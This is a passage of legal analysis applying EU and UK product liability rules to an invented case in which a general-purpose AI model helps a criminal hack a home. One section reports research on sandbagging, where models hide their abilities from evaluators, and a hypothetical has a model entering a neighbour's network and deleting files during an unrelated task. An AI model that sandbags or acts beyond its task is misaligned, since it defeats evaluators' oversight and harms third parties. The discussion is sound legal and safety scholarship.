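On a broad reading, she can. The duty is mandatory and is meant to find dangerous abilities before they hurt people. Recital 46 treats a product's lack of a legally required means of logging its operation as a breach of safety requirements. A missing log injures nobody by itself, so a rule can apparently count as a safety requirement even if it only helps people detect or trace a danger. The European Commission took a similar view of the AI Act in its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. Under that proposal, failure to meet the Act's requirements for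 high-risk systems was an important trigger for easing the burden of proof.

On a narrow reading, she cannot. Article 10(2)(b) concerns whether *the product* complies, whereas the evaluation duty concerns what the company does. Two developers could release identical models after very different tests. A logging function, by contrast, is a feature of the product. The Commission's remark also concerned high-risk systems, a separate category from general-purpose models. Finally, the Developer could argue that a duty aimed at systemic risk exists to prevent large-scale harm to society, not an injury in one home.

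That last argument is the weakest, since large-scale harm from hacking would consist mostly of many individual injuries. The distinction between the product and the company's conduct is harder for the woman to overcome. She would do better relying on the neighbouring duty to mitigate systemic risks, because a lack of safeguards is a property of the released model. If a court still rejected the presumption, it could consider the breach as one factor in deciding whether the model was defective.

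The claimant would also have to prove the breach. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, notes that the AI Act gives only the authorities access to the documentation it requires. She would therefore need a disclosure order or a published decision by the AI Office. A consumer lawyer writing in Advocate's *Products liability in the European Union* (2025) doubts that this presumption will spare claimants the arguments they already face in court.

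### A model that does what a criminal asks

Article 10(2)(c) applies if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and Rimkutė gives the example of an autonomous cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates and injures its user. In both cases, anyone can see that the product malfunctioned, even without knowing why.

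A model that breaks into a network at a criminal's request has done what its user wanted. The Developer would say that the model functioned correctly and that the use was unlawful. The woman could reply that the model has a second function, refusing such requests, and that this function failed. But that is a malfunction only if the model was supposed to refuse this request, and the parties disagree about how strong its safeguards should have been. Under recital 46, the presumption is meant for circumstances in which the defect is undisputed, so she would probably fail on this provision.

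The result could be different if nobody had asked the model to break in. Suppose a customer tells it to tidy up her own photo library, and it enters a neighbour's network and deletes files there. Her use is lawful and the model's behaviour is plainly wrong, so the case is much closer to that of the exploding bottle.

### From the defect to the break-in

Once the woman has established a defect, Article 10(3) requires the court to presume that it caused her damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Under recital 47, the court judges this mainly by looking at similar cases, and the first claimants may have few to cite.

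Wiped files are typical of an intrusion, so their loss fits a model with weak safeguards against hacking. Her physical injury fits less well because it also depended on the medical alarm. She may have to prove that part of the causal chain without the presumption.

It is less clear whether Article 10(3) would relieve her of showing that the criminal used this model. Rimkutė illustrates the presumption with a drone that has a known navigation defect and crashes. In that example, it is clear which drone crashed, but it may be unclear which tools an intruder used to hack a network. If the presumption covered that point too, anyone whose network was hacked could invoke it against any developer with a defective model. A court would almost certainly require some evidence linking this model to the break-in. If she provided it, the presumption could then help her by requiring the Developer to show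 that better safeguards would have made no difference.

It is also unclear whether a court can presume a causal link from a defect that was itself presumed. Article 10(3) applies where a defect "has been established". If the Developer withheld evidence and failed to rebut the resulting presumption of defect, the woman could argue that she had established the defect, and the Developer could reply that "established" means proved. Her reading seems better, since a court has to treat an unrebutted presumption as true. She should still specify the defect, because a court cannot tell what damage is typical of an unidentified defect.

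The Developer will also blame the criminal, but under Article 13(1) this does not reduce its liability. If a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage, the manufacturer remains liable in full to the injured person, though it may try to recover money from the criminal under national law. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who attacks a defective product by exploiting a weakness in its cybersecurity. In the invented case, the criminal instead uses the defective product as a tool. The wording of Article 13(1) does not distinguish between these situations, so it should cover both.

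However, Article 13(1) applies only if the defect was a cause of the damage. If the criminal would have broken in just as easily with another model, the Developer can still argue that the missing safeguards did not cause the damage.

### When proof is too difficult but a defect is likely

Article 10(4) contains the broadest presumption. It applies if, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, and shows that whatever she has difficulty proving is likely to exist. She must meet both conditions, so the product's complexity is not enough by itself.

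The woman has to argue that her difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the complex technologies that a court should take into account, along with the complexity of the data and of the causal link. A claimant suing over an AI system does not have to explain its specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to show. The defendant may dispute that the claimant faces excessive difficulties.

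In the invented case, the Developer could argue that the model's ability is fairly easy to prove. If it has disclosed a clear table of attempts and let an expert run the model, the woman's experts can count the successes and repeat the test. She may then be unable to rely on this presumption for the question of ability, although she will have the evidence to prove that ability directly. Proving it would be much harder if she had only millions of tokens of unsorted transcripts.

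Causation is different because nobody can repeat the crime with a better-protected model and see whether the criminal gives up. Much of the uncertainty concerns the criminal's skill and persistence, which are not technical matters. But the claimant can point out that Article 10(4) refers to difficulties "in particular" due to technical or scientific complexity, so other sources of difficulty may also count.

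### What "likely" means in different countries

The Directive does not define "likely". According to Recital 48, the usual national standard often requires a high degree of probability, which would undermine the right to compensation in such cases. "Likely" must therefore mean a lower probability. Rimkutė accordingly describes Article 10(4) as lowering the standard of proof.

How much the Article 10(4) presumption helps depends on the country's standard of proof. Suppose the experts agree that, of every 100 criminals who broke into a home with this model, 60 would have failed if the model had been properly safeguarded. If nothing else distinguishes this criminal from the others, there is a 60% chance that proper safeguards would have made him fail. A German judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so 60% would be too low without the presumption. An Irish judge, who applies the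 balance of probabilities, could find for the woman at 60% without it.

If only 40 of the 100 would have failed, the presumption would help her only if "likely" could mean less than an even chance, which is not its ordinary meaning. Recital 48 does not help her much either, since it is about national standards that require a *high* probability. Judges don't usually put percentages on such questions, but the example shows why the same evidence could succeed in one member state and fail in another.

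The final text of the Directive is easier for her to satisfy than the European Commission's 2022 proposal. The proposal, whose wording Advocate reproduces, also required the claimant to demonstrate that the product had contributed to the damage. She would have had to prove that the criminal used the model before she could rely on likelihood for anything else. The adopted Article 10(4) has no such condition, so she can try to show that the whole causal link, including the use of this model, is likely.

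Finland and Sweden may make the presumption easier to trigger. In August 2026, Reed Smith reported that their implementing proposals used less demanding language than the Directive's "excessive difficulties". The Directive does not expressly allow member states to vary this threshold, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether it permits the Nordic wording. A claimant in Helsinki could therefore win under the Finnish wording and then lose on appeal if the Court of Justice held that the Directive required the stricter test.

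*The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Jones Day, reports that the two countries also differ on procedure. Sweden's draft requires disclosure of evidence before a claimant can rely on excessive difficulties. Finland's does not require her to request disclosure first, though a request may strengthen her case. Asking for the test records is therefore safer in both countries. Sweden's draft also appears to allow the presumption of obvious malfunction even if the parties dispute the malfunction, which would give the woman a better chance there than recital 46 suggests.

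### Proof from circumstances and from other copies

A claimant who cannot trigger any presumption may still prove her case with circumstantial evidence. The leading decision is the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15), made under the old directive. A Frenchman, Mr W, received a hepatitis B vaccine in 1998 and 1999 and soon developed symptoms that led to a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. He and his family sued the manufacturer, but the appeal court in Paris dismissed the claim because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease.

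In its *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the lack of consensus did not have to defeat the claim. A national court may rely on evidence that is serious, specific and consistent, but it must also consider the manufacturer's evidence and find that a defect is the most plausible explanation for the damage. Three facts might together be enough: the short time between the vaccination and the disease, the absence of personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of reported cases after such vaccinations.

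The woman could assemble similar evidence. She might show that the break-in happened days after the criminal gained access to the model, that the criminal had no history of successful hacking, and that other victims had reported the same method of attack by users of the same model. None of these facts would settle the matter, but together they could make the model the most plausible explanation for the break-in. The Developer could answer that another model was available to the criminal at the time, a difficulty that Mr W's family did not face in this form.

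The Court also held that national legislatures and courts may not treat causation as automatically proved whenever a claimant presents certain predetermined facts. *If scientists quarrel whether a vaccine caused a disease, it's left to the courts* (2017), a commentary on the ruling, explains the Court's concern that a manufacturer might have to rebut such a presumption before the judges had considered its evidence. That would undermine the rule that the claimant bears the burden of proof.

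The presumptions in Article 10 do not breach this limit, because the EU legislature wrote them into the Directive. But Article 10(1) continues the old rule on the burden of proof, so *Sanofi Pasteur* should still restrict what member states can add. A national law would probably be invalid if it automatically treated a model as the cause of a user's break-in whenever the model scored above its developer's threshold in a later test. A judge could still weigh the outsiders' 54% alongside the other evidence.

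In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13), from 2015, the manufacturer had found that a component in its pacemakers and implanted defibrillators might be faulty. The risk of failure was 17 to 20 times higher than normal, according to the law firm Michelmores. Nobody had shown that the particular devices in the case were faulty, but the Court allowed all devices in the same group to be classified as defective because patients are entitled to expect a high level of safety (*Strict product liability for recall of medicinal devices*, 2015).

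Recital 30 of the Directive now reflects the ruling in *Boston Scientific*. For products with an especially high risk of causing damage, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Michelmores notes that lawyers have debated whether the ruling applies outside medicine. The recital's "such as" suggests that other dangerous products can qualify.

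The ruling adds less for software than it might seem to, because copies of the same model with the same safeguards are identical, and proof about one is proof about the others. The woman therefore does not need to examine the exact copy that the criminal used. Variants are harder. The Developer might offer the public a version with strict filters and businesses a version with looser ones, both built on the same model. If another claimant has proved that the business version is defective, the Developer could argue that the public version belongs to a different series. That seems right where the alleged defect lies in the filters, because the filters differ.

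### Whether Article 10(4) reverses the burden in practice

Industry groups opposed the broad presumption while the Directive was being negotiated. Project DISCO's *Product Liability Directive*, an article on a technology policy site, argued that easing the burden of proof should never amount to a "de facto reversal" or depend solely on a product's complexity, since that would effectively shift the burden for AI and other technological products. IADC's *Proposal for a new EU Product Liability Directive*, from an association of defence lawyers, objected that a manufacturer could face a presumption even after meeting its disclosure duties. Faegre Drinker (2025) called the new burden-of-proof framework probably the most worrying feature of the Directive for defendants.

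Under Article 10(4), the claimant must persuade the court that a defect is likely, so a product's complexity alone cannot trigger the presumption. Recital 48 gives "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof" as a reason for this condition. Jones Day reports that Sweden itself reads the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal, and concludes that makers of complex products will have to prove them safe without the claimant first having to prove a defect. That conclusion overstates the effect of Article 10(4), because the claimant must first show that a defect is likely.

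Academics tend to describe the change as partial. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats the Directive as part of a wider move towards stricter liability, in which reforms lower evidentiary thresholds and shift some of the burden to developers. Rimkutė similarly argues that the new rules on proof make an already strict regime stricter in practice.

The defendants' concern has some substance, especially in countries with a high standard of proof. Article 10(4) requires the court to consider all the relevant circumstances before it decides what is likely. By the time the presumption applies, the court will therefore have already weighed much of the Developer's evidence and found it unpersuasive. The Developer may have little left to rebut the presumption with, in which case the finding of likelihood could effectively decide the issue.

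The effect is greater if the court presumes both the defect and the causal link. Suppose it considers a defect 60% likely and, assuming there was one, considers it 60% likely that the defect caused the damage. The chance that both are true is

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

She could nevertheless win on both points. The same can happen outside the Directive, under the ordinary balance of probabilities, if a court considers each element separately. For a German defendant, though, it would be a large change.

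The consumer lawyer in Advocate has the opposite worry and calls the new regime "fool's gold". Because the defendant can contest both the excessive difficulties and the likelihood, the lawyer expects a "trial within a trial" that makes cases no quicker or cheaper. The lawyer thinks the only real benefit may be the presumption of a causal link for typical damage. In an elicitation dispute, experts might have to use the same transcripts to argue first about how hard the model's ability is to prove and then about the ability itself. A judge could limit the duplication by hearing both questions together, but the woman would still have to pay for an expert on both.

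## How a developer can rebut the presumption or prove the danger was undiscoverable

The Developer can rebut the presumption under Article 10(5) of the Directive by showing that the model was not defective or that the defect did not cause the woman's injury. Alternatively, it can accept that the model was defective and use the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. Only this defence requires the Developer to prove what better testing would have found.

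### Disproving the defect or the causal link

The Developer must disprove whatever the court has presumed. If the court presumed a defect because the Developer withheld its abandoned runs, handing them over late may not be enough. The Developer has to show that the model was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. It could let an expert retest a stored copy with ten attempts per task, but given the outsiders' 54% result, the retest would probably hurt its case. It might do better to prove that its existing safeguards, such as refusals and account checks, would have stopped an ordinary criminal whatever the model could do without them.

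To rebut a presumed causal link, the Developer could use its service records to show that nobody connected with the break-in had an account. It could also hire testers about as skilled as the criminal and see whether they can use another model to break into a copy of the woman's network. If they succeed easily, the missing safeguards probably made no difference.

Article 10(5) gives the defendant a right to rebut but does not specify how convincing the rebuttal must be. If Rimkutė is right that the burden of persuasion shifts, raising a doubt will not be enough.

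Proof of careful testing does not rebut a presumption of defect either. The best-known authority is *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), an English Queen's Bench Division judgment on the 1985 directive. It concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood authority argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions, but Mr Justice Burton held that it was irrelevant whether anyone could have avoided the infection. Later English judges have been more willing to consider that question, and none of these rulings binds a court in the EU.

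### Proving that nobody could have found the danger

To rely on the development risk defence, the Developer must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In an elicitation dispute, this means proving that the most advanced accessible methods would have missed the model's hacking ability. If the experts cannot agree on this, the Developer loses the point, whereas the woman would lose it in a negligence claim.

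The main interpretation of the defence comes from the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British statute that implemented the 1985 directive, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a producer could escape by taking its industry's usual precautions. The Court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not cite any British ruling that had applied the statute that way. But it agreed that the test is objective. Courts presume that a producer had the most advanced knowledge, so following its industry's practices and safety standards is not enough to establish the defence.

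A developer cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors also allowed only one attempt per task. A developer that ran no tests could in theory succeed if no known test would have revealed the danger, while a diligent one would fail if it had overlooked a published method that would have done so.

The knowledge must also have been accessible, and the Court left national courts to decide what that means. Its Advocate General, who advises the Court, had contrasted research in an international English-language journal with research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Mr Justice Burton accordingly referred to "non-Manchurianly accessible information", as quoted in *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another*, a summary by BIICL, a London legal institute.

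Much elicitation research easily meets this standard because it is free online and in English. A method that a competitor had developed and kept secret would probably not count. A developer's own unpublished method is a harder case, because in recital 52 the European Parliament and Council define the relevant knowledge by what is objectively accessible, not by what the company knows. The developer might therefore argue that the method falls outside the test, but a court would probably reject this because the developer itself had access to the method.

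### How long the Developer must keep up with research

Under the 1985 directive, the defence that a danger was undiscoverable depended on what could be known when the product was released. Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 directive adds the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), control includes the ability to supply software updates, so a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the model. If people download the model and run it themselves, the company may lose control much earlier, although a claimant could reply that the company can still publish a safer version.

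Because the word "or" joins the two periods, the Developer could argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable on the day of release. The woman would answer that this makes the added words about the period of control pointless. Recital 52 supports her, since it mentions only that period. On her reading, the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect at any time between release and the break-in. In the invented case, the outsiders measured 54% before the criminal acted. If they had published the result by then, the Developer could not claim that the ability was undiscoverable. The Directive sets no grace period for fixing a newly discovered danger, though a judge might be reluctant to hold a company liable if the result had appeared only the night before.

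Article 11(2) limits a different defence, in Article 11(1)(c), under which a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after release. The manufacturer cannot use that defence if the cause was within its control and was either software or a lack of updates necessary for safety. Suppose someone publishes a much better harness in March 2027, and the Developer argues that its model became dangerous only then. If an update could have strengthened the safeguards, Article 11(2) probably defeats the argument. But Article 11(2) does not restrict the development risk defence, so the Developer could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger before the harness appeared.

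### Countries without the defence

Article 18 allows member states to hold manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. A state may keep an existing rule of this kind if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new rule may cover only specific categories of products, and it must be a proportionate way to serve the public interest. The state must also hold off on the proposal for six months, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner.

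Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to Reed Smith. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for products of genetic engineering. Neither exception covers AI models in general, but a state could propose one that did.

### What counts as the state of the art

Published guidance is good evidence of what people knew. If a free public document recommends a method, a developer can hardly claim that the method was inaccessible. But a research paper may describe a method long before any guidance recommends it, so a developer that followed every guideline could still lose.

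The nearest thing to an international standard is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July 2026 by a network of nine countries and the EU. It advises testers to:

- run several trials of each task
- refine prompts and settings on separate tasks before the final test
- record the settings they tried and discarded
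- keep full logs.

It also warns that the number of attempts affects the result. The Developer could object that the guidance is for outside evaluators and formally excludes tests of AI agents, a category that would include most hacking tests. But the guidance also says that its practices apply to many agent tests, and it refers readers to AISI's research on hacking.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists generating several answers and choosing the best one as an ordinary elicitation technique. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI found that models succeeded only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens. It concluded that a failed run may show only that the budget was too small.

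The defence should fail in the invented case because repeated attempts were a cheap, published method well before January 2027 and could explain the outsiders' whole result.

A developer could point out that the field is unsettled. The UK AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". This might help explain why a reasonable company tested badly, which matters in negligence, but it does not show that nobody could have found the capability.

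The cost of testing raises a harder problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance rose with the computing budget without levelling off. If a defect is discoverable whenever an unlimited budget would reveal it, the defence will hardly ever apply to a hacking ability. The 1997 judgment concerns access to knowledge and leaves open how much a producer must spend on using it. A court might distinguish between a method that anyone could afford and one that would cost millions. That distinction would not help the Developer, because ten attempts at every task cost about $5,000.

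### If the model hid its ability

Suppose instead that the model is sandbagging and still scores 8% after ten attempts per task. After release, it turns out to be far better at hacking than any test indicated. This is the Developer's most realistic chance of using the defence.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether evaluators can recognise such a model. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform in tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly flagged all three models that had not been trained this way. With permission to train them and another 80 hours, it classified two correctly.

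Bringing out the hidden ability was much easier. Training on a single correct solution to a task from the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, and the researchers confirmed the result for those tasks only afterwards. Some honest models also improved by around ten percentage points, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

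More recent work confirms that researchers can often recover a hidden ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, did so without further training, by adjusting a model's internal activity to match its activity when it performed honestly. In eleven models they trained to hide an ability, they recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the reduced and full scores. The method recovered only 44% of the gap in one model built by another group and failed on models with a different kind of block.

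Detection is less advanced. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a study of small models told to underperform, describes methods for detecting sandbagging as "underdeveloped".

### Whether a hidden ability was discoverable

The Developer would rely on the poor results in detecting sandbagging, but it did not need to know whether its model was sandbagging. The alleged defect is a mismatch between the model's ability and its safeguards, so discovering the ability would have been enough. Taylor and colleagues recommended in December 2025 that developers train models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* described training on correct examples as the most widely adopted approach. Both papers were public before the Developer released its model.

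The Developer could reply that researchers built the models in these experiments to underperform, and that a model that came to sandbag in some other way might be harder to unlock. Taylor and colleagues give the same warning, and add that open-ended work, such as research, may have no correct solution to train on. That is less of a problem for hacking tasks with a hidden string, because the task's designer normally knows how to solve it.

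The results also partly support the objection that training can add ability. In one of Taylor and colleagues' models, training raised the hacking score by about 36 percentage points, although the model had been hiding only about 13. This makes it hard to measure how much a model was hiding. But even an exaggerated score would have warned the Developer before release, and the Developer could then have investigated further or strengthened the safeguards.

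The blood case gives the woman another argument. For part of the period it covered, no screening test for hepatitis C existed, so the authority could not tell which donations were infected. Mr Justice Burton still rejected the development risk defence, because the authority knew that some blood carried the infection, and a producer that keeps supplying a product despite a known risk does so at its own risk. On this reasoning, a developer that knows models can sandbag cannot rely on its failure to find out whether its own model does.

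Taken that far, the argument would almost abolish the defence for software, since every programmer knows that programs can contain hidden faults. The cases also differ because infected donations were exceptions within a supply known to be contaminated, whereas perhaps nobody has shown that this kind of model sandbags. The comparison would be closer if an earlier version from the same training process had sandbagged. It would also be closer if the Developer had tried to train out the hacking ability and then tested only with plain prompts, because Taylor and colleagues identify shallow attempts to remove dangerous abilities as a possible cause of accidental sandbagging.

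An expert could settle much of this by testing a stored copy of the January 2027 model with only the methods that were public before the break-in. If training on one correct solution raised the score from 8% to 50%, the Developer would struggle to argue that the ability was undiscoverable. If every method failed, the Developer would have strong evidence for its defence. A developer that had kept no copy would have to rely on research about other models.

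## Presumptions proposed in the EU, the UK and the US but not in force

Under the Directive, the woman must use the Developer's weak test as evidence that its model was defective. In a negligence claim she could challenge the test itself, but under most national laws she would have to prove both the Developer's fault and the effect of that fault. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal that never became law, would have eased that burden. The Law Commission of England and Wales and some American legislators have since proposed their own rules on proof, but none of these is in force either.

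### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The 2022 proposal covered damage that an AI system causes through someone's fault, by producing an output or failing to produce one. A break-in that the model carries out would be an output, and its failure to refuse the criminal's request might count as a failure to produce one. Member states would have kept their own definitions of fault and damage and their own standards of proof.

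The process began with disclosure. Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to hand over relevant evidence. High-risk systems are mostly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or critical infrastructure. As under the Directive, the claim had to be plausible and the disclosure necessary and proportionate. But Article 3 also covered people who had not yet sued, if the company had already refused their request. A court could also order the company to preserve evidence.

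If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would have had to presume that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. A developer that withheld its abandoned test runs, for example, would have faced a presumption that it had tested badly. The presumption was limited to the subject of the missing evidence, whereas the Directive lets a court presume a defect whatever the evidence was about. Refusing a claimant's written request before any court order would not have triggered the presumption.

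The last step was a presumed causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. Article 4 set three conditions:

1. The defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the output.
3. The claimant proved that the output caused the damage.

A presumed breach was enough for the first condition, so a court could have presumed both breach and causation against a defendant that defied a disclosure order. The Directive leaves it unclear whether a court can combine presumptions in this way. The defendant could rebut the presumption of causation by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

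Claimants would have had different rights depending on the type of system:

| Step | High-risk AI system | Any other AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to disclose or preserve evidence | Available | Not available under the proposal |
| Presumed breach after disobeying an order | Yes | No |
| Provider's faults that count for the causal presumption | Breaches of certain AI Act requirements | Breach of any duty of care meant to prevent the damage |
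| Presumed link from fault to output | Yes, unless the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove it | Only if the court finds the link excessively difficult to prove |

The European Commission chose rebuttable presumptions because it considered them the least interventionist way to help claimants. It rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof, which it feared would expose companies to more liability and slow innovation. Businesses had also warned against a reversal during the public consultation, while consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported no-fault liability with compulsory insurance. As a compromise, the Commission proposed starting with presumptions and reconsidering no-fault liability after five years.

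### Why a fault rule suits a bad test

Testing is something a company does, so it fits naturally into a rule about conduct. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University similarly argues that fault-based law can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but product liability law cannot hold a product to such standards, even though AI products now "behave".

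Suppose two developers release identical models with identical safeguards, one after a thorough test and the other after a single attempt per task. Under the Directive, either both models are defective or neither is. In a negligence claim, a court could treat the developers differently, and would directly consider how many attempts a careful company would have made. The low cost of ten attempts would be central to the woman's argument.

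The presumption would also have helped her connect the weak test to the model's output, which is hard to prove directly. Without it, she must show that a better test would have led to stronger safeguards, and that these would have stopped the model from helping the criminal. Under the proposal, she would have needed to show only that the weak test was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The Developer's own policy supports her case, since it called for stronger safeguards above 40%.

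The Developer would answer that testing a model does not change it. Recital 25 gives this answer some support, because it excludes breaches that are unlikely to affect what a system does, such as failing to file documents or register with an authority. But unlike filing a form, measuring 54% is supposed to lead a company to change its safeguards. The woman's argument would be much weaker if the 40% threshold assumed a single attempt.

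A fault rule would also have covered cases outside the Directive. The proposal applied to any type of victim and any type of damage that national law compensates. Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* notes that this could include pure economic loss and damage to professional property. A company whose factory the criminal had shut down could therefore have used the presumption in a country that compensates such losses. Coverage depended on when the damage occurred rather than when the model was released, so older models were included. The definition of a claim also did not require the system to have been released, which would have helped a stranger injured during testing.

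### Where the proposal would have fallen short

The proposal would probably have given the woman no right to disclosure, since a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it can hack. Without a disclosure order, the court could not have presumed a breach. She would have had to prove careless testing with the outsiders' score, published guidance and whatever else she could find. If she succeeded, she could have asked for the causal presumption, but she would also have had to persuade the court that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

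She might have avoided this problem by bringing a product liability claim in the same lawsuit and requesting the test records under Article 9 of the Directive. A factory owner could not have done so, because companies have no claim of their own under the Directive.

A later version of the text, circulated by the Council of the European Union (2024) to match the final AI Act, still limited disclosure to high-risk systems. It also kept the list of provider breaches that counted for those systems, which covered data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and corrective action. The list did not include testing as a separate item, although courts had to take the provider's risk management into account. A claimant injured by a high-risk system would have had better access to the test records but might have had to present weak testing as a failure of something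 else, such as robustness.

In a study for the European Parliament, Hacker (2024) recommended extending the proposed directive to general-purpose AI and to software more widely. That extension could have closed the main gap in the woman's case. Hacker also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and favoured replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state.

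Under recital 15, the proposal also did not cover damage from a human decision in which the AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to establish in such cases than in cases without AI, because a court can trace the damage to a human act. If the criminal had read the model's instructions and typed the commands personally, the woman could not have used the presumption. But she would still have had to prove that stronger safeguards would have kept the instructions from the criminal, which is no easier than proving that they would have stopped the model from acting.

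### Why the Commission withdrew it, and the argument over reviving it

The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and it did so that year. Its official reason was "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It left open whether it would try again in another form.

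According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the German centre-right MEP (member of the European Parliament) Axel Voss had already raised doubts about the overlap with the Directive in July 2024, but still saw enough "loopholes" in the product rules to continue with the proposal. The February announcement also followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit.

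The question came up again on 22 October 2026, when the European Parliament debated global AI governance. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal. He said the Commission had supported the proposal but met "big reluctance" in the Council, where national governments sit. He added that the AI Act and the Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

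Socialist and Green members want the withdrawn rules back. The Socialists and Democrats' statement, *S&Ds on AI governance*, calls the withdrawal a mistake and cites recent cyberattacks, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a new act to cover testing and development too. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues more narrowly that fines punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

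Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, led the opposition to new rules in the debate. She argued that the AI Act is already a comprehensive set of rules, parts of which do not yet apply, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. The division does not follow party lines exactly, since Voss, also on the centre-right, proposed an international inspection system with compulsory testing and liability requirements.

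The phone charger comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Directive will already let consumers sue an AI company without proving fault. New rules would matter more to people the Directive leaves out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, gives an example in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), describing MEPs' concern that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run harmful experiments. Kokalari's argument does not answer that concern, since the AI Act gives injured people no compensation. But reviving the 2022 text unchanged would do little for someone suing over a general-purpose model, who would still have no access to the test records.

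### The Law Commission's proposals for England and Wales

The Directive does not apply in England and Wales, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs liability for defective products. That Act also imposes liability without fault, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The Law Commission's *Product liability* describes significant obstacles to proving either, particularly in technically complex cases.

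The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on legal reform, began its review of product liability in December 2025. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) recorded calls for reform from lawyers, insurers, industry and consumer groups. According to *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project*, by the law firm Freshfields, the review would consider whether the burden on claimants is "too onerous". Freshfields wondered whether this might lead to rebuttable presumptions.

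The Law Commission's consultation paper of 8 October 2026 provisionally proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". It also proposes treating AI systems as products, however a company supplies them, and allowing compensation for destroyed or corrupted data.

The Law Commission's list of key proposals does not define the trigger or effect of either mechanism, so only the list's wording can be compared with the EU rule. "Exceptional" may be harder to satisfy than "excessive", the word in Article 10(4) of the Directive, because a difficulty can be excessive even if every claimant in that kind of case faces it. If most disputes over AI systems involve millions of tokens of transcripts and a company that holds all the records, the Developer could argue that the woman's difficulties are ordinary for such a case.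 She would reply that her difficulties should be compared with those in product claims generally.

The list also mentions only a presumption of defect, whereas the Directive lets a court presume the causal link too. The woman might therefore win on the defect but still have to prove that the criminal used this model and that better safeguards would have stopped the break-in. The risk-sharing mechanism might help with those points, depending on what it covers.

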